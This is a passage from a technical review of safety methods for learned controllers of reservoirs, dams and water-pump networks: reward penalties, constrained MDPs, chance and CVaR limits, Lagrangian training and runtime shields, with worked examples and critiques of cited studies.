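The reservoir network in *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration* uses both hard limits and penalties. Its simulator clips each release to the water available, and the reward falls in proportion to how far a level is outside the desired range. But clipping in the wrong place can hide a violation. The printed formulas add an overflow penalty when the next level is above the top of the reservoir, but the simulator has already cut that level back to the top. If the program follows the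 formulas, the overflow penalty never applies, and a reservoir loses the same amount of reward whether it spills a little or a lot.

### The Gym4ReaL dam and network

The dam problem in *Gym4ReaL* models Lake Como in northern Italy. Below −0.5 metres on the model's scale, the simulator allows no release. Above 1.25 metres, it sets the minimum and maximum releases to the same value, which depends only on the level, so the controller has no influence. Between those levels, the controller chooses a release each day, and Salaorni and colleagues score it on five terms.

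| Term | Points each day | What it is meant to prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deficit | Minus the unmet demand, not counting the minimum flow owed to the river | Water shortages |
| Overflow | −1 if the level is above an upper threshold | Flooding |
| Starving | −1 if the level is below a lower threshold | Draining the lake too far |
| Wasted water | Minus any release beyond the demand | Losing water that could be useful later |
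| Clipping | Minus the square of the gap between the requested and actual release | Impossible requests |

Each term has its own weight, which users set for their reservoir. The weights matter a great deal because the terms have different units. With equal weights, a day of overflow would be penalised no more than a shortage of 1 cubic metre per second, although the lake's outlet carries almost 480 cubic metres per second at the 1.25-metre level. A controller that requested a release of 200 at that level would lose about 78,000 points for clipping and 1 for overflow. The overflow penalty is also the same however high the water rises, so it rewards a policy for shortening a flood but not for lowering its peak.

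Salaorni and colleagues trained PPO on 52 years of daily records and tested it on the next 13. It scored better on average than four simple rules, varied little from year to year, and was much better at avoiding overflow. However, none of the four rules uses the lake level. They release a random amount, the middle of the allowed range, the maximum, or a running average of recent demand. The decisions of the lake's real operators, which can be reconstructed from the same records, would be a harder test.

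The network problem has 22 junctions, two tanks and two pumps. Supplying all the demand earns 1 point an hour. The overflow penalty starts when a tank is 90% full and rises steadily to 1 when the tank is full, enough to cancel the point for an hour of full supply. (The printed formula adds this amount to the reward, which would encourage overfilling, but the text clearly describes a penalty.) The reward has no penalty for a low tank, so running down the reserve doesn't reduce the reward until customers go short.

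Over 20 simulated weeks, with demand ranging from normal to extreme, DQN scored better than random switching, either pump running alone, and the control rules supplied with the network, which start a pump when its tank falls below 5 metres and stop it above 8. DQN's results also varied less, and Salaorni and colleagues credit its cautious pumping, which lowered the risk of overflow while still meeting most of the demand. The comparison somewhat favours DQN because it trained on the same score that the test used, while the supplied rules follow fixed tank levels.

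### The Soyang River Dam

The policy with the highest reward can also violate a safety limit most often. Sseguya and Jun (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Reservoir Operation and Flood Risk Mitigation*, applied three algorithms to the Soyang River Dam in South Korea, using daily data from 1993 to 2022. PPO earned the highest total reward and had the steadiest actions, but it violated the flood-control limit six times, while DQN and DDPG violated it once each. No policy exceeded the reservoir's total capacity, and on days of high inflow the learned policies typically had lower peak releases than the real operators did.

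This is the pattern to expect when the penalties for violations are too small. PPO gained more on the rest of the reward than it lost through its extra violations, so it ranked first by reward despite having the most violations. If Sseguya and Jun had not counted violations separately, PPO would have looked like the clear winner.

PPO might have had no violations with a higher weight on flooding, so the result doesn't show that it is inherently less safe than the other two algorithms. The counts are also small. If two equally safe policies had seven independent violations between them, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as six to one about one time in eight. Violations at a dam are often not independent, because a single flood can keep the water too high for several days. The counts also don't measure how far the water rose above the limit. If the violations happened in years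 that the policies had trained on, the policies could do worse in new floods.

### Where penalties work well

Penalties are popular because they need only one extra line in the reward and work with every algorithm that maximises a single number, including direct policy search. Ramirez and colleagues concede that moderate tuning is often enough to get an acceptable result. They also concede that methods which enforce a stated limit by adjusting the weight during training can oscillate or fail to settle, and that under either approach a limit met in training may not hold on new data.

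A penalty is also the better choice when crossing a limit is sometimes right. Donâncio and colleagues describe tanks with a 3-metre reserve. A controller that could never use this reserve would cut off the town during an emergency while the tanks still held water. With a suitable penalty for using the reserve, the controller would draw on it when the alternative was worse. A penalty also suits turbine starts at Baba, since the wear has a repair cost. Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences like these and constraints for non-negotiable requirements.

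The maximum water level that protects a dam is a hard limit. A penalty can still help by teaching the policy to stay well below it, while a separate check blocks any action that would exceed it. Park and colleagues combined the two. They kept the penalty after adding software to correct commitments that could not be met, and almost no violations remained to penalize.

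## Limits on average cost, on probability and on the worst cases

With a penalty, the designer chooses how heavily to penalize crossing a safety limit, and that weight determines how many crossings occur. The designer can instead state a constraint on violations separately from the reward and let the training program find a penalty weight that enforces it. The constraint can apply to the average amount of violation, to its probability, or to the worst cases. The choice matters because each version can rank the same two policies differently.

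### Three definitions

In a constrained Markov decision process, the controller receives two numbers after each step, a reward r and a separate cost c. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) credits this framework to Altman's work of 1999. The cost measures only violations, such as the hours a reservoir spends above its safe maximum level. Training looks for the policy that

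maximises E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] while keeping E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ b

where E is the average over the inflows the policy may meet, γ is the discount factor and b is the budget. Discounting applies to the costs too, so an hour of violation late in the year uses up less of the budget than an hour today.

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025), a set of industrial planning problems for testing such methods, describes the framework as keeping a policy within safe outcomes at all times. That is true only if the budget is zero. With an average budget of one hour a year, a policy may exceed the limit for 100 hours in one year out of 100 and not at all in the others.

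A chance constraint limits how often a violation happens:

P(limit crossed) ≤ ε

With ε = 0.01, the policy's probability of crossing the limit must be at most 1%, regardless of the size of the crossing.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a stated worst fraction of outcomes. For the worst 1%, β is 0.99 in the formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

CVaR = min over α of { α + E[ max(loss − α, 0) ] / (1 − β) }

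The minimizing α is the boundary where the worst 1% of cases begins, so a program can find it and the average over those cases together. A safety limit then takes the form CVaR ≤ L, where L is the highest acceptable average.

### A hundred small overtoppings or two large ones

Suppose engineers simulate two policies for the same dam over 1,000 years. Under policy A, water rises 0.1 metres above the top of the dam in 100 of those years. Under policy B, it rises 5 metres above the top, but in only two of the years.

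| | Policy A | Policy B | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average overtopping per year | 0.01 m | 0.01 m | Neither |
| Chance of overtopping in a year | 10% | 0.2% | B |
| CVaR over the worst 1% of years | 0.1 m | 1.0 m | A |

The averages are the same because 100 × 0.1 and 2 × 5 both equal 10 metres over 1,000 years. The worst 1% of those years is ten years. All ten have 0.1 metres of overtopping under policy A, while under policy B two have 5 metres and eight have none, which averages 1 metre. The formula gives the same results, with α = 0.1 for A and α = 0 for B.

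The settings matter as much as the type of limit. If the chance constraint applied only to overtopping by more than 1 metre, it would favour A, because overtopping under A never reaches that depth. If CVaR covered the worst 10% of years instead of the worst 1%, both policies would have the same CVaR, 0.1 metres.

Engineers can supply part of the answer by estimating the damage. A concrete dam may withstand a thin sheet of water flowing over it many times, while the same flow may erode an earth dam until it fails. But even with a reliable estimate, someone has to make a value judgment about whether frequent small losses are better or worse than a rare disaster with the same average loss. The people who live below the dam have a stronger claim to make that judgment than the programmer who picks ε or β.

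Policy B's figures are also much less certain. If its true chance of overtopping is 0.2% a year, there is about a 13.5% chance that another 1,000 simulated years would contain no overtopping, and B would then look perfect by all three measures.

### The limits compared on one power system

Khojaste, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, compared these approaches on gas plants that back up offshore wind. They computed the plans exactly, without reinforcement learning. One plan minimised average cost and ignored risk. Two others minimised average cost under a cap, one on the average amount of unmet demand and the other on the share of hours with any unmet demand (0.5%). A fourth minimised CVaR, the average cost in the worst 10% of hours. They fitted the model to data from 2006 to 2020 and simulated the plans on 17 years between 2006 and 2023. Splitting their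 yearly results at the end of 2020 shows how the plans did in years not used to fit the model. Costs here are relative to the plan that ignores risk.

| Plan | Unmet demand, to 2020 | Cost, to 2020 | Unmet demand, 2021–2023 | Cost, 2021–2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest average cost | 4,251 GWh | 100 | 3,239 GWh | 100 |
| Cap on average shortage | 3,322 GWh | 103 | 1,050 GWh | 90 |
| Cap on probability of shortage | 3,321 GWh | 102 | 1,675 GWh | 93 |
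| Lowest CVaR | 2,635 GWh | 114 | 293 GWh | 100 |

The two caps produced almost identical shortages in the years used for fitting. In the new years, 2021–2023, the cap on probability left 60% more unmet demand than the cap on the average. This is expected because a limit on probability ignores the size of a shortage, although three years from one system are thin evidence. Both capped plans also cost less in the new years than the plan that minimised cost without considering risk, because shortages add to the cost and were more common than in the fitting years.

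Khojaste and colleagues also applied CVaR to a weekly model of a hydropower reservoir, with inflows based on the Waitaki catchment in New Zealand. As they increased risk aversion, the plan started burning fuel at higher lake levels to save water. This is hedging, but they report only the reservoir plans, not the shortages or costs from simulating them.

### How the Lagrangian method finds the weight

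The Lagrangian method is a common way to train a policy under a budget. It subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, as a penalty does, but adjusts the weight during training. The policy trains on

r − λc

and after each batch of simulated experience the program updates the weight λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − b))

The weight rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. The step size η sets how fast.

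Suppose a reservoir may exceed its safe level on an average of one day a year, and the best policy at weight λ exceeds it on 5 − λ days a year, or on none if λ is 5 or more. With η = 0.5 and a starting weight of zero, training goes as follows.

| Round | Weight λ | Days over the limit | Days over budget | Next weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |
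| 4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 3.875 |

The weight approaches 4, the value at which the policy exactly meets the budget. The engineer had to choose only the budget and did not have to guess the weight.

In practice, programs update the weight without first finding the best policy for its current value. The standard version in *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of power-system problems for testing learned controllers, improves the policy with PPO while updating the weight from the measured costs.

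*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) says that, given unlimited data, the method is guaranteed to converge to the best policy within the budget. This is because the problem has a zero duality gap, which means that at the right weight λ, the best value of the reward minus λ times the excess over budget equals the best reward possible within the budget. So in principle, replacing the budget with a weight loses no reward.

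However, the best policy may have to be random. At the dam described earlier, holding all the extra water earns 120 points a year at a 2% risk of a breach, and holding half earns 50 at a 1% risk. If the owner accepts a 1% risk, tossing a coin each year between holding everything and holding nothing earns 60 on average, which beats holding half. (This is a counterexample to Khojaste and colleagues' claim that a policy without randomness is always among the best under limits of this kind.) Without the coin, the weight moves back and forth around its break-even value, and the policy switches between holding everything and holding nothing. The average risk over training meets the limit, but the policy in use when training stops may exceed it.

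The guarantee also does not cover the intermediate rounds, and every round in the table is over budget. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) identifies the weight's slow adjustment as a weakness of the method, since the weight cannot jump to the right value when a violation occurs. Larger steps make the weight overshoot. With η = 1.5 it jumps from 0 to 6, where the policy gives up more benefit than it needs to, and with η = 2.5 it swings around 4 without settling. Rare floods make the swings worse. Most batches of simulated years contain no flood, so the measured cost is zero and the weight drifts down until the next flood pushes it up again.

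These violations are harmless in a simulator, but they are a good reason not to train this way on a real dam. Even after training converges, a policy that meets its budget in training may exceed it on a wetter river. Islam, Yao and colleagues warn in *Neuro Symbolic Pump Scheduling* that learned pump controllers can violate safety limits in use, even when their training explicitly accounted for safety.

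Results on other industrial problems are mixed. Ramanujam and colleagues tested five constrained learning algorithms, two of them Lagrangian, on nine tasks such as scheduling power plants and managing stocks. Some tasks were manageable, but others exposed what they call fundamental limitations. Their power-plant task also shows that designers must still judge what to treat as a cost and what to leave in the reward. Running a plant for less than its minimum time counts as a cost, while failing to meet customers' demand is still a penalty in the reward.

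*Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) presents a method that guarantees, at every step, that a learned controller's total loss so far exceeds a trusted controller's by no more than a set percentage. With a tolerance of 10%, if the trusted controller would have lost 100 points by noon, the learned one may have lost at most 110. The method permits an action only if it leaves enough margin to stay within this limit when later conditions are unfavorable. If the trusted controller performs badly, the guarantee still allows the learned one to do slightly worse.

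### Limits for an hour, a season and several reservoirs

A limit on the probability of violation means little unless it states the period it covers. A chance constraint that allows a 5% risk of violation in each hour permits an average of 438 hours of violation a year. If an owner wants at most a 1% risk over the whole year and divides it equally among the hours, the risk in each hour can be only about one in a million.

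Limits on single steps can also miss shortages that build up slowly. If a town receives 10% too little water for 30 weeks in a row, no single week is extreme, so a limit on the worst 1% of weeks may never take effect, even if the year is the worst in a century. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that minimises the CVaR of the cost in a single step, and distinguishes this from the CVaR of accumulated costs. The first suits flood peaks and the second suits droughts.

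A limit over a whole season allows all the permitted violations to fall in one bad week. Khojaste and colleagues describe separate daily and yearly caps, and a limit on consecutive hours of shortage, which they enforce by adding a counter to the state. A similar approach helps a learned controller keep to a seasonal budget. Sauté PPO, one of the methods in *PowerZooJax*, includes the remaining budget in the policy's observation. A dam controller that has used four of its five permitted violation days by July can then act more carefully than one that has used none.

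*Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) argues that the Lagrangian method suits limits on quantities that accumulate over a long period, while filters that check each step, such as shields, usually need a very precise model. A dam needs both cumulative and step-by-step limits, because shortages build up over months and a flood can overtop it within hours.

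Several reservoirs on one river raise a further question. If each of four reservoirs stays within its limits 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all four do so together only 81% of the time. A joint chance constraint applies to the whole group:

P(every reservoir stays within its limits) ≥ 1 − ε

The simplest way to enforce it is to divide the permitted risk equally among the reservoirs, a method named after the mathematician Bonferroni. With ε = 5% and four reservoirs, each gets 1.25%. This is safe but can be wasteful, because a half-full reservoir doesn't need its share while a nearly empty one may need more.

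### Four dams on the Columbia River

Cohn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Coordination of Cascaded Hydropower under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, used a joint chance constraint to control a model of the McNary, John Day, The Dalles and Bonneville dams on the lower Columbia River. They used model predictive control rather than reinforcement learning, and they note that reinforcement learning gives no explicit guarantee of meeting reservoir limits at a chosen reliability. Every hour, the controller makes a new 24-hour plan. The constraint applies to all four reservoirs together in each hour, not to the year as a whole.

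The new element is that the uncertainty depends on the controller's own decisions. Hourly records show that forecasts of the inflow to a dam become less accurate when the dam upstream releases more water. The model therefore calculates the variance of the next forecast error as

variance = constant + a × (last error)² + g × (upstream release)

where the release is the one whose water is due to arrive now, three to ten hours after it left the dam upstream. A large release increases the variance downstream, so the controller keeps a wider margin there. Cohn and colleagues compared this with a version whose margin assumes a fixed variance, and with three other forms of predictive control. All but the first controller below aimed for 95% reliability.

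| Controller | Energy in the year | Violation index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treats the forecast as certain | 26,567 GWh | 4,428 |
| Robust, covers a set range of errors | 26,599 GWh | 1,815 |
| Plans for 1,000 sampled errors | 26,600 GWh | 1,922 |
| Chance constraint, fixed variance | 26,600 GWh | 1,771 |
| Chance constraint, variance depends on releases | 26,609 GWh | 1,365 |

The index is the amount by which storage fell below a floor, in million cubic metres, summed over all hours and reservoirs. Storage has historically stayed above this floor about 90% of the time, so the index measures unusually low water and does not include flooding.

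Most of the improvement comes from having a safety margin at all. A fixed margin cuts the index by 60%, and making the margin depend on releases cuts the remainder by another 23%. This second reduction ranged from 13.4% to 34.2% across the settings tested. The gain in energy was at most 12.8 GWh, or 0.05% of the year's output.

With the release-dependent variance, lowering the permitted risk from 25% to 1% raised energy output slightly, from 26,597 to 26,618 GWh, because the controller kept the reservoirs fuller and each unit of water fell further. A limit against flooding would instead reduce output, because it requires keeping space empty in the reservoirs.

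The test conditions were favourable. Cohn and colleagues simulated the water year from October 2023 to September 2024, which lies inside the 2018–2025 data they used to fit the uncertainty model. They also drew the simulated forecast errors from a normal distribution, as the controller assumes. Such a distribution makes extreme errors very rare, so the results can't show whether the 95% would hold in an exceptional flood.

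A method that shifts the permitted risk towards the reservoirs closest to their limits met the joint target in more hours than Bonferroni's equal split did, at every reliability level. It takes more computing, but needed less than two seconds per plan for a system of twelve dams.

### CVaR at Daecheong Reservoir

A chance constraint gives little guidance once a violation is unavoidable, because it doesn't distinguish small excesses from large ones. Koo (2025), in *Model predictive approaches for real-time reservoir flood control under uncertainty*, uses CVaR for this reason at Daecheong Reservoir in South Korea. This controller also uses predictive control rather than reinforcement learning, although a neural network supplies its inflow scenarios. *Incorporating Risk in Operational Water Resources Management* similarly proposes limits on "exceedance risk" modelled on CVaR for the Netherlands.

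Every hour, Koo's network generates 1,000 possible inflow series. A clustering program reduces them to between 10 and 50 representative ones, and the optimiser plans releases that keep the CVaR of the water level below a threshold. The plan must also meet limits on the lowest reservoir level and on the river level at a downstream station. The operator sets β, and higher values make the plan more cautious.

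Koo explains that CVaR should be a limit here, not part of the objective, because an optimiser that minimised the CVaR of the water level would keep lowering the reservoir even when it was already safe, and would send more water downstream for no benefit. The official flood level is 80 metres above sea level, but the reservoir had not reached it in 20 years, so a limit there would almost never affect a decision. Koo instead sets the limit at 78.4 metres, a level that operators would prefer not to exceed. This limit is soft, so the optimiser can exceed it for a heavy penalty and still produce a plan when a flood is too large to contain.

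Koo tested the controller on floods from August 2011 and August 2012 and compared it with a deterministic controller, which plans for the average scenario.

| Controller | Peak level, 2011 | Peak level, 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average scenario only | 11.1 cm above the threshold | 5.4 cm below |
| CVaR, β = 0.7, 10 scenarios | 8.9 cm above | 10.1 cm below |
| CVaR, β = 0.99, 10 scenarios | 7.0 cm above | 16.4 cm below |
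| CVaR, β = 0.99, 50 scenarios | 4.4 cm above | 18.5 cm below |

More caution lowered the peak level in both floods, as intended, but slightly increased the release. With ten scenarios and β = 0.99, the highest outflow in 2011 was 3,636 cubic metres per second, against 3,577 for the deterministic controller. The peak levels differed by only a few centimetres, and both floods were moderate, with peak inflows about half that of the 2020 flood in Koo's data. Koo also concedes that the test provides little evidence about protection downstream, because the dam's releases barely affect the level at the station in the river model.

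If the ten scenarios are about equally likely, the worst 1% and the worst 10% both consist of the single worst scenario, so β = 0.99 is no stricter than β = 0.9. That may be why both settings produced the same 7.0 centimetres in 2011. At these settings, the controller resembles the robust pump controller of Ürkmez and colleagues, which has to keep tanks within their limits for every demand error in its model.

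Koo attributes the deterministic controller's excess in 2011 mainly to scenarios that did not reproduce the sudden rise in inflow. The CVaR controller gets its scenarios from the same network, so the same fault may explain part of its smaller excess. Raising β only gives more weight to the worst scenarios the network generates, so it cannot correct for the fact that a real flood can rise faster than any of them.

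## Runtime checks that block or replace unsafe actions

Penalties and cost budgets shape a policy during training, but they cannot stop a particular bad water release afterwards. A shield can, because it uses a model and a stated limit to block or replace unsafe actions at run time. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a rule that lists the permitted actions for each state. If the policy chooses an action that is not on the list, the shield replaces it with one that is.

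### A shield for a water tank

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning and illustrated them with a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the inlet valve is open and not at all when it is closed, and users draw 0 to 1 litre a second. To limit wear, each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The learning program learns to save heating energy without being told how energy use depends on the water level. The shield uses only the limits and the ranges of flow.

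Suppose the valve opens at level L. It then stays open for three seconds, in which 3 × 2 = 6 litres may arrive while nobody draws any. The shield counts any level above 99 litres as an overflow, so it requires

L + 6 ≤ 99, which gives L ≤ 93

and forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Closing has a similar limit. In the three seconds after the valve closes, users may draw 3 litres and nothing replaces them. The level must not fall below 1 litre, so the valve may close only at 4 litres or more.

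An alarm set at 99 litres would go off too late, because the valve might have to stay open for another two seconds. The shield avoids this problem by checking in advance every situation that could follow from an action.

For more complex systems, a computer finds the limits by treating the problem as a game. One player sets the valve, and the other chooses the inflow and outflow within the assumed ranges and tries to break a limit. The computer marks every situation from which the second player can force a violation, and the shield permits only actions that avoid those situations. The tank's game has 602 situations, and building the shield took less than a second.

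A shield can act before the policy, by limiting it to a list of safe actions, or after it, by replacing any unsafe action it chooses. Alshiekh and colleagues used the second arrangement for the tank. The learning programs found the best policy with or without the shield, but much faster with it.

The shield has to stay on after training. If the program credits an unsafe choice with the reward of the safe action that replaced it, training doesn't teach the policy to avoid that choice. Penalising corrected choices helps, but the final policy may still make them.

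### What the guarantee depends on

The proof shows that a shielded tank stays within its limits as long as it behaves in ways the model allows. This holds for any policy, including an untrained one. Within the assumed ranges, the shield also blocks no more actions than necessary.

If the inflow rises to 3 litres a second, perhaps because the mains pressure has risen, the shield still lets the valve open at 93 litres. Up to 9 litres may then arrive in the next three seconds, raising the level to 102 litres and overflowing the tank. The proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to this tank because it assumed a lower inflow. The highest safe level for opening the valve is 99 minus three times the highest possible inflow, so an engineer who expected 3 litres a second would have forbidden opening it above 90.

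In this construction, any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the shield, because the shield only has to work where the model is right. After such behaviour occurs, every action counts as acceptable, so a shield built exactly this way would block nothing from then on. A real installation needs a separate rule for this event, such as an alarm and a switch to conventional control.

A change in the outflow can make a shield impossible. If users could draw 2 litres a second while the open valve supplied only 1, the tank could run dry from any starting level, however the valve was controlled.

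*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* updates the shield from new data as the controller runs, which is one way to correct a model that may be inaccurate. Safety then conflicts with exploration, because finding out whether a blocked action is dangerous means trying it. At a dam, decades of data may also contain no flood large enough to correct the model.

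Another response is to accept some risk. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of every action in every state and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. In a small test world where an agent could slip into lava, shielded agents still fell in a few times at thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. An agent without a shield earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. With a threshold of zero, the shield assumes the worst behaviour its model allows, so for a dam, someone has to decide the largest inflow the model should include.

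### When no release is safe

A shield needs a safe action to fall back on. The simulated train in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) always has one, because it can brake. A reservoir may not always have one, because its dam can't stop the river from flowing in.

The small reservoir from the first section holds 100, loses 1 a week to evaporation, and can release 20 a week without damage downstream. Suppose its engineers assume that one week of the flood season may bring 60, and that every other week brings at most 21. The reservoir can absorb the flood if

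S + 60 − 20 − 1 ≤ 100, which gives S ≤ 61

where S is the storage when the flood week starts. Until the flood comes, the shield must also keep storage from rising above 61 in ordinary weeks. Both requirements lead to the same rule, which is to release at least S − 41. At a storage of 50, the shield blocks any release below 9, and at 61 it insists on the full 20.

This shield amounts to a rule curve that keeps 39 units of flood space, and it reduces the water and power available just as a rule curve does. Each extra unit of assumed flood lowers the permitted storage by one unit. To be safe against a flood of 90 units, the reservoir could hold only 31 units beforehand. A flood above 121 units would be unsafe even if the reservoir started empty.

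*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) calls a filter perfect if it intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest set of states from which safety can be maintained. In this example, the set is every storage level up to 61. The definition covers only states inside the set, but a reservoir can end up outside it if a week is wetter than assumed or a gate jams.

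Suppose storage is 80 when the flood of 60 arrives, and the spillway can pass at most 15 in the week.

| Release | Through the spillway | Over the top of the dam | Total flow in the river |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 15 | 4 | 39 |
| 24 | 15 | 0 | 39 |

The river carries 39 either way, but the larger release keeps water off the top of the dam. A shield that treats 20 as an absolute limit would block the better action. Its designers therefore have to rank the limits, for example by putting the dam's survival above the safe river flow, and specify what the shield should do when it cannot meet them all. The ranking alone may not determine how much to release in advance, because that also depends on how likely the larger flood is. If only 30 arrives, a release of 20 does no harm and leaves 89 in storage, while a release of 24 floods some land without any benefit. This uncertainty may be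 a reason to let an operator overrule the shield.

The filter in *FAITH* (2026) returns an action even when none passes its safety test. One neural network scores the danger of each action. A second learns to change the policy's action as little as possible, with a heavy penalty if the result fails the test. When every action fails, the penalty pushes the second network towards the action with the lowest danger score. Such a filter could still choose a release from a dam in an extreme flood, but the score is learned and may be wrong in conditions unlike the training data. The dam's designers would also have to decide how the score should weigh overtopping the dam against flooding a town downstream.

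### Supervisors for pump networks

Researchers at Aalborg University in Denmark built an early runtime check for water networks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Control for Water Distribution Networks* (2021) describes a supervisor that predicts the result of each action and substitutes a safe one if the prediction crosses a limit. It was meant to let a program learn on a working network, where its early mistakes would otherwise be dangerous. The researchers tested it in simulation and in experiments. Val Ledesma (2022) wrote a dissertation with the same title, co-advised by someone from the pump manufacturer Grundfos.

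The predictions come from a simple linear model that doesn't need accurate dimensions for the network. This is practical because utilities often lack a reliable model of their network, but the supervisor then needs a safety margin. For example, a tank with a floor area of 500 square metres that gains 100 cubic metres an hour rises 1.2 metres in six hours. If the model uses an area of 600 square metres, it predicts a rise of 1 metre. The margin has to cover the 20-centimetre difference, and more if the supervisor predicts further ahead.

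In 2026, Islam, Yao and colleagues tested a supervisor made of written rules in *Neuro-Symbolic Pump Scheduling for Safe and Cost-efficient Water Distribution Networks*. The test network was D-Town, a standard benchmark with 400 junctions, 11 pumps and seven tanks. The pumps form five groups, each either on or off, so there are 32 possible actions every hour. A variant of DQN learned to choose an action based on tank levels, demand and electricity prices. Its reward encouraged low cost and included a penalty for tank levels below 20% or above 80%.

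Each hour, the supervisor checks the learned controller's proposal against rules in a fixed order:

1. If a tank is already outside its range, correct it.
2. If recent trends suggest that a tank will soon leave its range, act early.
3. If demand in a zone calls for it, adjust the pumping there.
4. Otherwise, carry out the learned controller's proposal.

The utility can change the permitted levels, for instance between seasons, by editing rules, without retraining the neural network. Islam and colleagues ran the controller with and without the supervisor for 168 simulated hours and measured the share of hours in which each tank stayed in range.

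| | Tank 1 | Tank 3 | Tank 4 | Tank 5 | Tank 6 | Tank 7 | All six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned controller alone | 84% | 64% | 61% | 80% | 98% | 69% | 76% |
| With the supervisor | 97% | 94% | 62% | 92% | 83% | 81% | 85% |

The average normalised cost rose by 30%, from 0.168 to 0.218, though Islam and colleagues call the increase modest. They applied a non-linear formula to the cost before averaging it, so the cost in money could have risen by more or less than 30%.

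Even with the supervisor, the tanks were out of range 15% of the time, not counting Tank 2, which none of the 32 actions affects. One reason is that Tanks 6 and 7 depend on the same pump group, but the rules consider only Tank 7. With the supervisor, Tank 7's compliance rose by 12 percentage points and Tank 6's fell by 15, so the two together did slightly worse. Tank 4's level changes fast but responds to the pumps after a delay, so corrections came too late. The rules are also incomplete by design. The first acts only after a violation has begun. The second extends recent trends but, unlike the water-tank shield, doesn't work out the worst that could follow.

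The typical remaining violation was about 7% deeper, measured as average severity divided by frequency. The definition of severity implies a fraction of the tank's height, and the figures are too large for that, but the comparison holds whatever the scale. The simulator also kept every tank's level between 10% and 90%, which may have hidden deeper violations.

The evidence that the supervisor improved compliance is weaker than it looks from the very small p-values. Islam and colleagues treat 1,008 tank-hours as independent observations, but a tank that is too full at noon will probably still be too full at one o'clock, and all the data come from one simulated week. The researchers plan longer tests with more varied demand. Testing the rules alone would also help, because the published comparison can't show whether the learned controller adds anything to the rules.

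Tanks 6 and 7 show how a correction for one limit can break another. Park and colleagues avoid this at their pumped-storage plant by applying two corrections in a deliberate order. The first reduces a power commitment to what the stored water allows. The second fits the commitment to the range the plant can deliver and can only reduce it further, so it never undoes the first. Their software also removes most impossible commitments before the policy chooses, so the second correction mainly handles changes in water level during the hour.

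### Limits tied to a trusted controller

*Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* also uses a runtime check, which limits how much worse a learned controller may do than a trusted one. The check compares the two controllers' total risk so far. Each hour's risk is the squared difference between the tank's water level and its normal level, plus the squared energy use. The trusted controller runs at the same time on a simulated copy of the tank with the same demand. The permitted excess is λ, so λ = 0.4 lets the learned controller's total risk be up to 40% above the trusted one's.

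Blocking only the actions that would exceed the limit now can lead to an hour in which every action exceeds it. Suppose λ is 0.4, the trusted controller has accumulated a risk of 100, and the learned controller has used its whole allowance of 1.4 × 100 = 140. The learned controller's real tank is 5 cubic metres below its normal level, while the trusted controller's simulated tank is almost exactly at that level. In the next hour the trusted controller adds 1, which raises the allowance to 141.4. The learned controller adds at least 5² = 25 whatever the pumps do, so its total reaches at least 165.

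To prevent this, the method holds back part of the allowance in proportion to the square of the gap between the real tank and the copy. An action that would move the real tank far from the copy then fails the check while there is still time to return. With this reserve, the trusted controller's action always passes, so the set of permitted actions is never empty. The proof assumes that the controller knows how pumping changes the level.

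The researchers simulated a year of hourly pumping to 80-cubic-metre rooftop tanks on 20 buildings. They repeated the test with large random changes to demand. The risk ratio below is the worst in the test data, apparently relative to the best possible control with all demand known in advance. (The printed definition divides by the trusted controller's risk, but that would give the trusted controller a ratio of exactly 1.)

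| Controller | Average energy cost | Worst risk ratio | Worst risk ratio, altered demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted controller | $7,344 | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| Learned controller alone | $6,169 | 6.17 | 11.00 |
| Learned with a limit on average risk | $6,584 | 4.60 | 7.68 |
| Combined, λ = 0.4 | $6,872 | 2.76 | 4.36 |
| Combined, λ = 0.8 | $6,690 | 3.40 | 5.68 |

The combined controller kept about 40% of the learned controller's savings at λ = 0.4 and 56% at λ = 0.8. Its worst risk stayed within the guaranteed multiple of the trusted controller's, even when demand was altered. The controller trained with a limit on average risk was cheaper, but its risk reached much worse extremes.

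This guarantee doesn't keep the tank above any particular level. When the altered demand doubled the trusted controller's worst ratio, the permitted risk doubled too. The choice of trusted controller can therefore matter more than λ. Another conventional controller in the same study had a worst ratio of 1.14 at almost the same cost as the trusted one, but it needs an accurate forecast of the next hour's demand.

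### Learned corrections to a conventional controller

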